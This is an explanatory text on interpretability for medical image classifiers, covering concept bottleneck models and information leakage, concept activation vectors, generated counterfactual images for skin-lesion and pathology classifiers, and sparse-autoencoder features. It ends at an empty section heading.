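Designers can choose labels before training a network and train a unit to match each one, rather than looking for words that fit the units afterwards. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built such a network to grade osteoarthritis, a disease that wears away joint cartilage, from knee X-rays. The network first predicts ten findings that a radiologist would name, such as bone spurs, and then computes the grade from only those ten numbers. The layer of labelled units is called a concept bottleneck because everything the network uses from the image must pass through it. Researchers had built simpler versions for faces and animals in 2009, but ordinary networks soon overtook them in accuracy. The language model Steerling-8B has since used the same idea.

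### Two stages and two losses

Call the X-ray x. The first stage, g, is an image network that turns x into a list of predicted findings, ĉ. The second stage, f, is a much smaller network that turns the findings into a predicted grade, ŷ:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ) = f(g(x))

Four of the ten findings are bone spurs, one for each side of the thighbone and of the shinbone. Four more are hardened bone at the same sites. The last two are narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides of the knee, a sign of lost cartilage. Radiologists had scored each finding by severity, so the units predict how severe a finding is rather than just its presence. Radiologists use these same findings to assign the overall grade, which is a version of the Kellgren-Lawrence scale that runs from 0 to 3.

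Training needs a loss, which is a number that measures how far a prediction is from the right answer. This network has one loss for the findings and one for the grade:

L_C = (ĉ₁ − c₁)² + (ĉ₂ − c₂)² + … + (ĉ₁₀ − c₁₀)²

L_Y = (ŷ − y)²

Here c and y are the radiologists' values. Joint training fits both stages at once by minimising L_Y + λL_C over all the training X-rays. The constant λ sets the weight of the findings relative to the grade, and Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for the knee X-rays.

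The other option is to train the stages separately. The first stage learns from L_C alone, so the grade doesn't affect how it predicts a bone spur. The second stage can learn either from the radiologists' findings, which Koh and colleagues call independent training, or from the first stage's predictions, which they call sequential training. Joint training also adjusts the first stage to reduce errors in the grade, so a unit can become less accurate at predicting its labelled finding if that makes the grade more accurate.

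### What the labels cost in accuracy

The data were 36,369 X-ray readings from 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis or were at risk of it. An ordinary network of the same design, trained on the grade alone, had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.441 grades on new patients. The joint and sequential versions both had an error of 0.418, and the independent version had an error of 0.435. When trained on a quarter of the data, the sequential version did about as well as the ordinary network trained on all of it.

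The knee is a favourable case because the ten findings more or less define the grade. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, gave the second stage the radiologists' true findings and measured an error of only 0.16. Most of the network's error therefore comes from misreading the X-ray rather than from combining the findings badly. Koh and colleagues also tested the method on identifying 200 species of bird from 112 attributes such as wing colour. The ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of photographs, compared with 19.9% for joint training and about 24% for separate training.

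### Asking about a bone spur

A radiologist can test whether the grade would change without a particular bone spur by editing the spur's value. The first stage runs as usual and gives ten numbers. She sets the number for that spur to zero, leaves the other nine alone and runs the second stage again. If the grade falls from 2 to 1, the network's answer depended on the spur. This intervention on a labelled unit gives her a counterfactual in terms she already uses. To test the grade with no bone spurs anywhere in the knee, she would have to set all four spur values to zero.

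Like the bank customer's counterfactual, this one describes only the system. Koh and colleagues imagine a case in which swelling accompanies arthritis but does not cause it. Editing the swelling value would then change the predicted grade, but reducing the swelling in the patient's knee would not change the arthritis.

The same edit lets an expert correct a mistake. To simulate this, the researchers replaced predicted findings with the recorded ones, starting with the findings whose correction had helped most on a separate set of patients. Correcting two findings cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent version did best, as one would expect, because its second stage had been trained on recorded findings.

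No radiologist made the corrections in this test, and two features of its design probably exaggerate the gain a clinic would see. First, the simulated expert always agrees with the record. Second, radiologists had scored spurs and hardened bone only in people with at least one clearly arthritic knee at some visit, and the researchers entered zero for everyone else. A corrected spur value above zero therefore gives the model information about the patient's past or future grades that a doctor could not get from the X-ray. Measuring how much correction helps in practice would require trials with doctors.

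One version got slightly worse at predicting the grade when Koh and colleagues replaced its predicted findings with the correct ones. They had trained its two stages jointly with λ = 0.01, which gave errors in the findings little weight in training. Its units were still labelled with the findings, but the second stage had learned to use them for other information.

### How one finding comes to carry another

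Leakage is information in a labelled unit that the label does not mention. For a simple case, suppose that a knee's true grade is the number of problems it has out of two, a bone spur and a narrowed joint space. All four combinations are equally common. The bottleneck has only one unit, labelled "bone spur", which gives the probability of a spur. Training could arrive at these values, with a second stage that doubles the probability:

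| Knee | "Bone spur" unit | Spur reported (above 0.5) | Computed grade | True grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0.05 | No | 0.1 | 0 |
| Narrowing only | 0.45 | No | 0.9 | 1 |
| Spur only | 0.55 | Yes | 1.1 | 1 |
| Both problems | 0.95 | Yes | 1.9 | 2 |

The spur unit is correct every time, and the grade is correct after rounding. But the grade depends on narrowing, which has no unit of its own. The network encodes the narrowing in the exact value of the spur probability, which a user would interpret as a degree of confidence.

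Suppose the user asks what grade the knee with both problems would get without the spur, and sets the unit to 0. The computed grade is 0. The right answer is 1, because the joint space is still narrow, but the edit removed the information about the narrowing along with the spur. Corrections fail in the same way. If a doctor looks at the knee with only a spur, confirms the spur and sets the unit to 1, the grade rises from 1.1 to 2, which is wrong even though her input was accurate.

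Training would produce such a unit when it lowers the total loss. A unit that gave only 0 or 1 would have no error on the spur, but the best grade the second stage could then compute is 0.5 or 1.5, with an average squared error of 0.25. The leaky unit has an average squared error of about 0.10 on the spur and 0.01 on the grade. With λ = 1, the total loss is 0.25 for the accurate unit and 0.11 for the leaky one, so training favours the leaky unit. With λ = 10, the leaky unit's total rises to 1.04 while the accurate unit's stays at 0.25, so training favours the accurate unit.

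Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe how leakage could matter in medicine. In their example, a network recommends cancer treatment using biopsy findings such as the tumour's grade, which describes how aggressive it looks. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the biopsy findings don't record, so the network may learn to encode an estimate of the spread in its predicted grade. A clinician who corrects the grade then also changes the hidden estimate, and the new recommendation has no sound medical basis.

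### Leakage in experiments

Margeloiu and colleagues tested the knee model for leakage by training networks with a single finding in the bottleneck. Given the finding's true value, the second stage predicted the grade poorly, with an error between 0.59 and 0.80 depending on the finding. Joint training reduced the error to between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the full model's 0.42. The largest gap was for a finding whose error fell from 0.80 to 0.44. A unit that predicts the grade so much better than the finding it is named after must also carry other information about the grade. The separately trained versions had errors close to those obtained with the true findings, and the researchers concluded that independent training may be the only safe choice.

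Separate training does not always prevent leakage, though. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a first stage to give the probabilities that a handwritten digit is a 4 and that it is a 5, then trained a second stage to tell from those two probabilities whether the digit was odd or even. They had removed every 4 and 5 from the images, so the true answer was always "no" for both digits, and the second stage should have been right only about half the time. It was right 69% of the time.

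The first stage had never seen the odd-or-even task, so training could not have taught it to encode the answer in its predictions. Its predictions still carried that information because a predicted probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and different digits lie at different distances. The second stage only had to learn which probabilities went with odd digits. Information can leak this way whenever the second stage learns from predicted values, as in sequential training.

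Mahinpei and colleagues also built a task with three independent yes-or-no properties, in which the answer is "yes" if at least two of them hold. The bottleneck had labelled units for only two of the properties. Someone who knows the true values of those two can be right 75% of the time, because the answer depends on the third property whenever the two differ. Jointly trained networks were right more than 90% of the time. Ranking cases by either labelled unit's output alone placed a case with the missing property above one without it about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for an unrelated unit. Adding an unlabelled unit to represent the missing property didn't reliably help. In some runs the added unit did not represent that property, and the labelled units still contained some information about it.

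A model can be accurate even when its labels are meaningless. When the researchers defined 100 concepts by drawing random dividing lines through the space of images, a second stage used the predicted concept probabilities to classify digits as odd or even with 92% accuracy. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the named findings are the right ones, or even relevant.

### Does the finding come from the right part of the image?

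A unit that predicts bone spurs should respond to the edge of the bone. Margeloiu and colleagues tested whether units in a bird model responded to the matching body parts, using saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a unit. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg, with both independent and joint training.

The researchers suspected that saliency maps might be unsuited to the job, and there is evidence for that. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on pictures with captions printed in them and worked out whether each network relied on the picture or the caption. They then showed saliency maps to 50 people, who correctly identified which one the network relied on 52% of the time. Both saliency methods in that test were among the three that Margeloiu and colleagues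 used.

Changing the image is a more direct check. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out and pasted them onto new backgrounds, giving each species its own type of background in training and shuffling the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got 63% of the shuffled images wrong and the bottleneck versions 48 to 50%, which suggests that the labelled layer blocked some of the background's influence. But about 7% of the predicted attributes were wrong, up from about 3% on the original photographs. That rise may come partly from attributes the network inferred from the background and partly from the pasting itself. Raman and colleagues also found in 2025 that predicted concepts can depend on the wrong region, according to Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026).

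It is easier to check whether the grade depends on a finding. *Knee-xRAI* (2026) describes a system that measures findings separately and uses them to grade knees on the full scale of 0 to 4. When the researchers removed the evidence about joint space, the share of grade-4 knees it recognised fell from 88% to zero, and the share of grade-3 knees fell from 76% to 19%. An explanation that cites joint space therefore refers to something the system uses. The system's statements about bone spurs deserve less trust, because their agreement with human labels averaged 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and was only 0.10 at one of the four sites.

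### Measuring leakage

Accuracy can't reveal leakage, as the table of four knees shows, so researchers have looked for a separate measure. Parisini and colleagues compare how much a predicted finding reveals about the grade with how much the true finding reveals. Their concepts-task leakage score for finding i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ, y)/H(y))

H(y) is the entropy of the grade, which measures how uncertain the grade is to someone who knows nothing about the case. I(ĉᵢ, y) is the mutual information, which measures how much learning the predicted finding reduces that uncertainty.

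In the table, the grades 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. Knowing whether there is truly a spur leaves two equally likely grades, or 1 bit, so it removes a third of the uncertainty. Knowing the unit's exact value removes all of it. The score is 1 − ⅓ = 0.67, even though the unit's accuracy on spurs is 100%. A companion score, for interconcept leakage, uses the same comparison to test whether two predicted findings carry more information about each other than the true ones do.

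Parisini and colleagues trained two networks on synthetic pictures of coloured shapes, and both had perfect accuracy on the concepts and on the task. When they replaced every predicted concept with its true value, one network stayed perfect, while the other's task accuracy fell by 67 percentage points. The leakage scores distinguished the two networks. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the concepts-task score and the accuracy lost when true values replaced predicted ones ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, compared with −0.06 to 0.82 for an earlier measure.

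Other groups published measures in the same month. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) adds concepts one at a time, starting with the least relevant, and measures how much the predicted values outperform the true ones. In one example, a unit labelled "young" encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the network recognise men. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tested another information-based measure, mostly on synthetic data, and found that its stability depends on the model used to estimate it.

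A low score can also mean that the network does not use its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concepts-task scores for four designs. The plain bottleneck scored 0.05, and two designs that give each concept richer values scored about 0.10 and 0.11. The fourth scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer from the image without using the concepts. Its concept values are therefore free of leakage but do not explain the decision.

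### Remedies

Parisini and colleagues found that raising λ reduces leakage but never eliminates it, and that setting λ too high worsens task prediction. Leakage also grew when they removed some concepts or made the second stage too simple for the task. They advise first training a second stage on the true findings. If even a flexible one can't predict the grade well, the findings are incomplete, and the designers should add more findings or give up on a bottleneck for that task.

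The most reliable way to prevent leakage is to train the stages independently and round every predicted finding to yes or no. In the table, 0.55 and 0.95 would both become 1, so they could no longer carry any information about narrowing. Parisini and colleagues measured practically no leakage in such networks. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because even rounded values of their 100 random concepts allowed 78% accuracy. Rounding also lowers accuracy when the findings are incomplete.

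A gentler approach penalises a unit for carrying information beyond its concept. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the usual training makes a unit encode its finding but doesn't stop it from encoding other information too. They add a third loss that, for a yes-or-no finding, pulls the unit towards 3 when the finding is present and towards −3 when it is absent, whatever else the image shows. They also add random noise to the unit, which blurs any small differences that remain.

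This gives an edit a definite meaning, because "no bone spur" now corresponds to one value. The bird network of Koh and colleagues had no such value, because a score would have to be infinite to mean complete certainty. They instead set the unit to the 5th or 95th percentile of its values in training. Almudévar and colleagues report that their networks are easier to interpret and respond better to edits than earlier designs.

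Espinosa Zarlenga disputes that leakage needs to be removed. He argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a network without leakage will be too inaccurate to use. He thinks the priority is that corrections still work, so he adds a loss equal to the task error when every labelled concept has its true value. This trains the second stage to handle corrections while keeping unlabelled information available.

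He tested this on birds, using a network with only 22 attributes and 500 unlabelled units. This network identified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a network without leakage, and the two predicted the attributes about equally well. Correcting attributes improved the first network's accuracy further. On average, the two networks shared 4.3 of the five units with the most weight for each species.

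These results show that leakage and useful correction can coexist, which the earlier papers had doubted. The case for leaky models is weaker when the goal is to explain a single decision. The gain of 26 percentage points has to come from information outside the 22 attributes, so for many birds the attributes can't be the full reason for the answer, even if the top five weights look similar. When a network uses rounded, independently trained concepts, those concepts fully explain its answers because nothing else enters into them, though the answers are less accurate. This counts against Espinosa Zarlenga's reply that no network can be fully explained with an incomplete list of concepts. A hospital would have to give up either some accuracy in the grade or part of the explanation. Parisini and colleagues would avoid leaky designs in high-risk uses, and that seems the safer rule for a user who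 wants to ask "what if?" questions about a diagnosis.

### Concept directions in a network already trained

A bottleneck requires someone to record the findings for every training image before training begins. Kim and colleagues proposed concept activation vectors for networks that already exist. The user collects images that show a concept, such as stripes, and some random images. The network processes both sets, and a simple classifier learns a flat boundary that separates their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the images with the concept.

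The next step is to see whether a small move in that direction raises the score for an answer. If a is the list of activations for one image and h(a) is the resulting score, the sensitivity is the directional derivative

S = lim (h(a + εv) − h(a)) / ε = ∇h(a) · v, as ε shrinks to zero

The gradient, ∇h(a), lists how fast the score changes with each unit. In a layer of two units with gradient (2, −1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), S is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. A step of 0.1 towards the concept therefore raises the score by about 0.04.

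S applies to a single image, but Kim and colleagues mainly report the share of a class's images for which S is positive. That share measures how consistently the concept pushes the model towards the answer, but not how strongly. S also describes only a very small step, so it doesn't show whether removing the concept would change the answer.

Kim and colleagues applied the method to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For level 4, the concepts that doctors use had high scores and an irrelevant one had a low score. For level 1, the score was also high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with level 2. The network often graded level-1 eyes as level 2, and the high aneurysm score was a plausible reason for this known error. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give the aneurysms less weight at level 1. Concept vectors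 can help find such a problem, but they don't give her a labelled value to correct.

The results also depend on which images define the concept. When Kim and colleagues used photographs of chief executives to define "CEO" and sorted pictures of stripes by that direction, pinstripes came first, presumably because the direction had picked up the suits. Even a random collection of images yields a direction, so the researchers repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images for comparison. They discard a concept if its scores don't differ consistently from one half. *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (2024) applies a similar test with 20 comparison sets for each concept. This filters out meaningless directions, but a direction can still pass if it consistently represents something other than the intended concept, such as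 the hospital markings that Yan and colleagues warned of.

An ordinary network may also represent the findings too poorly for them to be recovered. When Koh and colleagues trained simple classifiers of this kind on their ordinary knee network, the typical error on the findings was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck model.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, in *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network*, have since found a way to edit a trained network. They use 200 images with a concept and 200 without it to find the units whose activations differ most between the two sets. To simulate the concept's presence, they set each of those units to its median value on the images that have it. In a network that classifies drawings of trains, they changed about 16 of some two million units and got the expected output in 98% of tests. For concepts irrelevant to the network's task, they found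 no units that separated the images well. The researchers could work out what each edit should do because exact rules determine the type of every train, but few collections of real images have such rules.

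## Edited medical images that show what would change a diagnosis

Editing an image tests the whole network, from pixels to diagnosis. Editing a labelled unit shows how the rest of the network responds to that unit, but not what in a real image would have changed it. Image editing also works on classifiers without labelled units, because an expert can compare the original image with the edited one and name the difference.

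Choosing the edit is the hard part, because an unrestricted search can find meaningless specks that change the classifier's answer. Researchers therefore use a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images, to redraw the picture until the answer changes.

### An audit of five skin-lesion classifiers

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) audited five networks that classify skin lesions as malignant or benign. DeepDerm reproduces an academic network once acclaimed for matching dermatologists. ModelDerm 2018 is an early version of a classifier later approved for use in Europe. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are smartphone apps, and the fifth network imitates the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition. The test images showed only melanomas and harmless lesions that resemble them.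 None of the networks performed satisfactorily on 282 photographs that were absent from the training data of all five.

The researchers trained a separate generator for each classifier on each of two kinds of image, ordinary photographs and dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument. Call the original image x, the classifier's malignancy score f(x) and the generator G. The scores run from 0 to 1 in ten equal bins, numbered 0 to 9, and the user requests an image in bin c. Training pushes the generator towards three goals:

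- G(x, c) should look real to another network that is learning to tell real images from generated ones.
- f(G(x, c)) should be close to c/10 + 0.05, the middle of the requested bin.
- G(G(x, c), c₀) should be close to x, where c₀ is the original image's bin.

A lesion with a score of 0.32 is in bin 3. When asked for bin 8, the generator should produce an image that scores about 0.85, and it should restore the original when asked to return that image to bin 3. This last goal limits the edits, because the generator can't easily restore details it has erased. DeGrave and colleagues gave this goal a weight of 3, instead of the 100 used by the method's inventors, so that the changes would be visible. The edits are therefore not the smallest that would change the diagnosis.

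They also fixed a flaw in the original method, which compared generated images only with real images that had the requested score. If rulers appeared more often beside high-scoring lesions, the generator could learn to add rulers even if the classifier ignored them. The new version compares generated images with all real images.

For each lesion, the generator drew a "benign" and a "malignant" version on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold. Two dermatologists compared the versions without knowing which was which. They chose the one that looked more like melanoma, then described the differences in their own words. After each had described 100 pairs, the researchers grouped the descriptions into a list for the remaining pairs, though the dermatologists could still add to it. The main differences were:

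| Difference | Effect on the classifiers | Medical standing |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Sound |
| Irregular network of pigment | Towards malignant for DeepDerm and both apps, on dermoscopic images | Sound |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards malignant | Sound |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Towards malignant, most clearly for the competition network | Sound |
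| Brown spots on nearby skin | Either way, depending on the classifier | Doubtful: may reflect age or sun exposure |
| Hair on nearby skin | Usually towards benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes towards malignant on photographs | Doubtful: may reveal the part of the body |
| Pinker image | Either way, depending on the classifier | Almost certainly an artefact of lighting or camera |
| Darker nearby skin | Towards malignant on photographs | Worrying: may reflect skin tone or lighting |

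A darker lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier. Darker nearby skin was most prominent for the competition network, which had trained only on images of light skin. DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether the generator was changing skin tone or lighting, but either would be a problem, since cameras often render dark skin poorly. Roxana Daneshjou, a co-author, suggests in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a training set may have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. That could explain some of the results for hair on photographs, but on dermoscopic images hair usually made a benign answer more likely.

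The edited images also helped to separate reasonable mistakes from bad ones. Scanoma wrongly classified one lesion as malignant, partly because of its dark colour and irregular pigment, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have ordered a biopsy. ModelDerm classified a melanoma as benign, and the edited version it classified as malignant had a paler lesion, more redness and less hair nearby. Dermatologists would not normally find a dark lesion reassuring, so a doctor who saw both images would have good reason to distrust the classifier's answer.

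Colour was the only property the researchers could change by itself with standard software. They tinted all 20,260 dermoscopic images and ran the classifiers again. A pinker tint moved DeepDerm's predictions towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, which matched the pattern in the generated images. The other rows of the table had no such independent check.

### How SCALE redraws a cancer slide

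Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, and scans of these slices can contain billions of pixels. Maps of the regions that matter to a classifier are of limited use here because the evidence may be spread over the whole slide. *SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that picks a concept associated with another diagnosis and redraws parts of the slide to show that concept.

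The classifier under study processes a slide as a set of small square tiles. An encoder network, already trained on pathology images, turns tile i into a list of 1,536 numbers, xᵢ. The classifier gives each tile an attention weight aᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and bases its prediction on the weighted average of the lists.

SCALE gets its candidate concepts from a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features, trained on 141 million tiles from 10,484 slides. It illustrates each feature with the ten tiles that activate that feature most. For example, one feature's top tiles show striated muscle. SCALE also averages the activations of all 12,288 features over each set of ten tiles to get a prototype, p.

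To choose a concept, SCALE measures how much more active each feature is in the target class, counting tiles by their attention weights. If zᵢⱼ is the activation of feature j on tile i, then

Γⱼ = (average of Σᵢ aᵢzᵢⱼ over target-class slides) − (average of the same sum over present-class slides)

The feature with the largest Γ becomes the concept. SCALE then edits the tiles with the highest attention weights, moving each tile's feature activations z towards the prototype and mixing the result with the original list:

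z′ = (1 − s)z + sp

x′ = (1 − β)x + βD(z′)

D is the part of the autoencoder that turns features back into the encoder's numbers. The usual settings are s = 0.9 and β = 0.1. If the autoencoder rebuilt every tile perfectly, x′ would be 91% original tile and 9% prototype.

A diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise, then draws tissue to match x′. It works through overlapping windows of four by four tiles, replacing only the selected tiles in the middle of each and blending the edges into the existing tissue. Each window starts from the already edited slide, so neighbouring edits join up. Finally, the original encoder and classifier process the redrawn tissue.

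Qin and colleagues tested nine changes of diagnosis on 134 slides. For normal colon tissue, the average probability of a tumour approached 1 after SCALE had edited about 6% of the tiles. For prostate tissue with the second most severe growth pattern, editing about 1% of the tiles raised the probability of the most severe pattern above 0.9. Changing head-and-neck cancer slides from positive to negative for human papillomavirus (HPV) required editing about half the tiles. In the other direction, the probability of HPV-positive cancer reached only 0.7 with every tile edited. The chosen concept alone is evidently not enough for a confident HPV-positive classification.

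Six pathologists reviewed 30 cases, two pathologists per case, without knowing which method had produced which image. In 55 of the 60 assessments, they rated SCALE's image more plausible than those from two simpler methods. In 58 of the 60, they judged that the edited image matched the requested class better than the original did. Neither comparison included a real slide of the requested class, so the review does not show that the edited tissue could be mistaken for real tissue.

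The researchers acknowledge that SCALE edits whole tiles and can't yet change a particular gland or cell. It may also fail to isolate a property that the encoder represents poorly.

### Images that no patient could yield

A generator may draw skin or tissue that could not exist. Whether this matters depends on the purpose. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues that clinical plausibility is unnecessary for auditing a classifier. Its method finds similar images, identifies the pixel values that influenced the classifier's output on them, and inserts those values into a healthy image until the output changes. The edited image can reveal a real weakness in the classifier. But a doctor diagnosing a patient needs to know how the classifier responds to images that could come from a patient.

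DeGrave and colleagues had both dermatologists screen the generated images and dropped any that either rejected. They kept a lesion only if its edited versions passed for all five classifiers. The results therefore come from lesions that are relatively easy to edit, and may not hold for the rest. Realism also depends on the type of scan. For eye disease, *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025) reports that experts could not tell generated retinal photographs from real ones, but could pick out generated cross-sectional scans more often than chance.

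Generated images can have faults that are easier to measure than to see. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 80% of its generated skin-lesion images had an average colour outside the range that covers 99% of real images. The cause was the average colour of the random noise from which the diffusion model starts. Correcting it reduced the share to between 7% and 13%. Without that correction, an audit of classifiers as sensitive to colour as DeepDerm and Scanoma could have measured their response to the tint added by the generator.

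### Several properties changing at once

Rahman and colleagues' generator has a separate setting for each of seven signs on a checklist that dermatologists use. Turning up the pigmentation setting raised another network's reading of pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations, but raised its reading of blue-white veil by 7.2. A classifier that relied only on the veil could therefore respond strongly to the pigmentation setting, and an auditor would wrongly attribute its answers to pigmentation.

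To find out how often this happens, the researchers paired images that differed in one sign but were nearly equal in the other six, then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. They therefore knew which sign each classifier relied on. The audit identified the correct sign for all 16 of these classifiers, which covered four signs. Concept activation vectors, the method of Kim and colleagues, did so for 11. When a second network supplied the labels, the audit was correct for all 12 classifiers it could test, which covered three signs.

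An earlier version of the test had failed. The researchers had trained a "veil" classifier without matching the two training groups on other signs, and the audit reported that the classifier relied on blood vessels and pigmentation. Very few of the images showed a veil, so the groups differed much more in their blood vessels than in the veil. The audit therefore probably described the classifier more accurately than the researchers' "veil" label did.

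They also ran the audit on 18 classifiers trained on shuffled labels, which had no real relationship to the images. Some of these classifiers still gave statistically significant responses, so significance is too weak a test. The size of the response was more informative. In the final test, turning up pigmentation raised the melanoma score of all 21 properly trained classifiers. After adjusting for scale, the rise was about four times as large as for the classifiers trained on shuffled labels. For the 15 properly trained on the main dataset, the average rise multiplied the predicted odds of melanoma by about 23. This is good evidence that the classifiers use pigmentation or something that comes with it, since the pigmentation setting also changes the veil.

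Qin and colleagues face a similar problem, because a prototype contains every feature active in its ten tiles. They tried steering the chosen feature alone, but this often damaged the image or changed other properties. A user who takes the feature's label as the reason for the new diagnosis therefore overlooks much of the edit.

### Different edits, same verdict

Suppose a classifier scores a lesion at 0.40 and calls anything above 0.50 malignant. Darkening the lesion would add 0.15, and adding brown spots to nearby skin would add 0.12. Either change alone would reverse the diagnosis. If the generator only darkens the lesion, the doctor sees a medically sound reason and never learns that brown spots would have had the same effect. If it makes both changes, she may think both were necessary.

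DeGrave and colleagues trained new generators to check whether their results depended on a particular one, and found that the same attributes varied. They also combined the dermatologists' answers for about 100 lesions of each image type. This makes their account of each classifier's general behaviour more reliable, but a single pair of images still shows only one way to change a diagnosis.

SCALE offers even less choice because it fixes the concept for each change of diagnosis before processing the slide. Every normal colon slide therefore gets the same explanation, apart from the location of the edits. Qin and colleagues varied the location, strength and extent of the edits. Choosing tiles by attention changed the prediction at least as much as choosing them at random. Because they didn't vary the concept in these tests, another concept might have reversed the diagnosis just as easily.

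### Whose name for the difference?

Two experts may describe the same edit differently, or both may miss what mattered. DeGrave and colleagues reduced the first risk by using independent, blinded descriptions, and the tinting experiment supported their reading of "pinker skin" as a change in the whole image's colour. They admit that the way people usually describe images may hide patterns specific to the classifiers. The dermatologists would also seldom notice a faint change, so it would rarely be counted even if it had a large effect.

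The pathologists who reviewed SCALE had an easier task because they only had to judge whether an image matched a stated diagnosis, not say what had changed. The same encoder guides SCALE's drawing and supplies the classifier's input, so an edit could affect the classifier through something no pathologist can see.

### Do medical features deserve their labels?

Other studies have tested the labels of medical features directly. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on a network that represents chest X-rays. MedGemma, a Google model that reads medical images, labelled each feature based on the X-rays that activated it most. MedGemma then used the label to pick out the activating X-rays from a set in which half activated the feature. About 30% of the autoencoder's 8,192 features were inactive, and only 21 distinct labels reached 70% accuracy, compared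 with two for the network's ordinary units.

Some of the best labels combine a disease with equipment, such as a collapsed lung with "multiple lines/tubes in place". Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a tube, so the feature may be responding to the tube rather than the disease. MedGemma's test can't show which one it responds to if the two usually appear together, and no radiologist checked the labels.

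Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, got better results on CT and MRI scans. They took the 100 most coherent features from each of two networks, and a model chose the right label from five for 83 features of one network and 70 of the other, compared with about 20 by guessing. The four wrong labels came from randomly chosen features, so the model could often choose the right label even if it was vague. The study also excluded scans showing disease, and the labels mostly describe the type of scan and the part of the body, which would not explain a diagnosis.

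Features from a control network with random weights were much worse for recognising anatomy. They scored at most 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, compared with about 0.82 and 0.85 for the trained networks. This shows that the trained features contain learned information. But the labelling test did not include the random network, so it does not show whether that network's features would also get good labels, as those of random language models did in earlier work.

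### Acting on a feature

If a feature tracks something irrelevant, removing it should improve the classifier. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, tested this on images of prostate tissue. They had images of the same 8,141 samples from two scanning set-ups, so any feature that distinguished the two sets had to reflect the set-up rather than the patient. They set the features that best distinguished the sets to zero and trained a classifier on the rest to predict whether the cancer would return.

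The gains were small. The researchers measured the chance that a patient who relapsed would score higher than one who did not. On the two familiar set-ups, removing 256 features raised this from 69.3% to 69.6%. On four unfamiliar ones, removing 3,500 of the 3,840 features raised the average from 60.9% to 62.2%. The original network without an autoencoder reached 61.4% and remained the best on one of the four.

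Editing the image can also miss the reason for an answer when that reason is the wording of the question. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) found that vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, often change their answers when a question is reworded. A model may answer "no" when asked whether an X-ray shows a pneumothorax and "yes" when asked whether the same X-ray shows a collapsed lung, which is the same condition. The study tested models on 26,850 questions about chest X-rays with 92,856 rewordings, and the rate of reversed answers ranged from 3% to 37%.

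A model can have a low reversal rate without reading the X-ray. The larger version of MedGemma reversed 9.4% of its answers on one set of questions, compared with 18.2% for the smaller version. But when the researchers replaced the X-ray with a blank image, the larger version gave the same answer 85% of the time and the smaller one 66%. Some of the larger version's consistency probably comes from answering without using the X-ray.

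In the smaller version, Sadanandan and Behzadan traced some reversals to one sparse-autoencoder feature, which they interpret as responding to formal wording. Its activation was 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 for "Big heart?". Activation was high for a formal question containing the word "evidence" and low for a casual one, so the word itself did not explain the pattern. When the feature is active, the model tends towards answering "no".

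They then tested the feature on 158 reversed answers. Cancelling the change in its activation undid 45% of the shift between "yes" and "no" on average, and restored the original answer in 23 cases. For those 23, the question's formal wording explains the reversal better than anything in the X-ray. Setting the feature to zero for every question reduced reversals from 15.6% to 10.8% and accuracy from 78.2% to 76.9%, while doing the same to a random feature had no effect. Rewriting every question in one standard form, which doesn't require looking inside the model, reduced reversals to 12.4% and lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points.

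## Classifiers that justify a decision by pointing to training images

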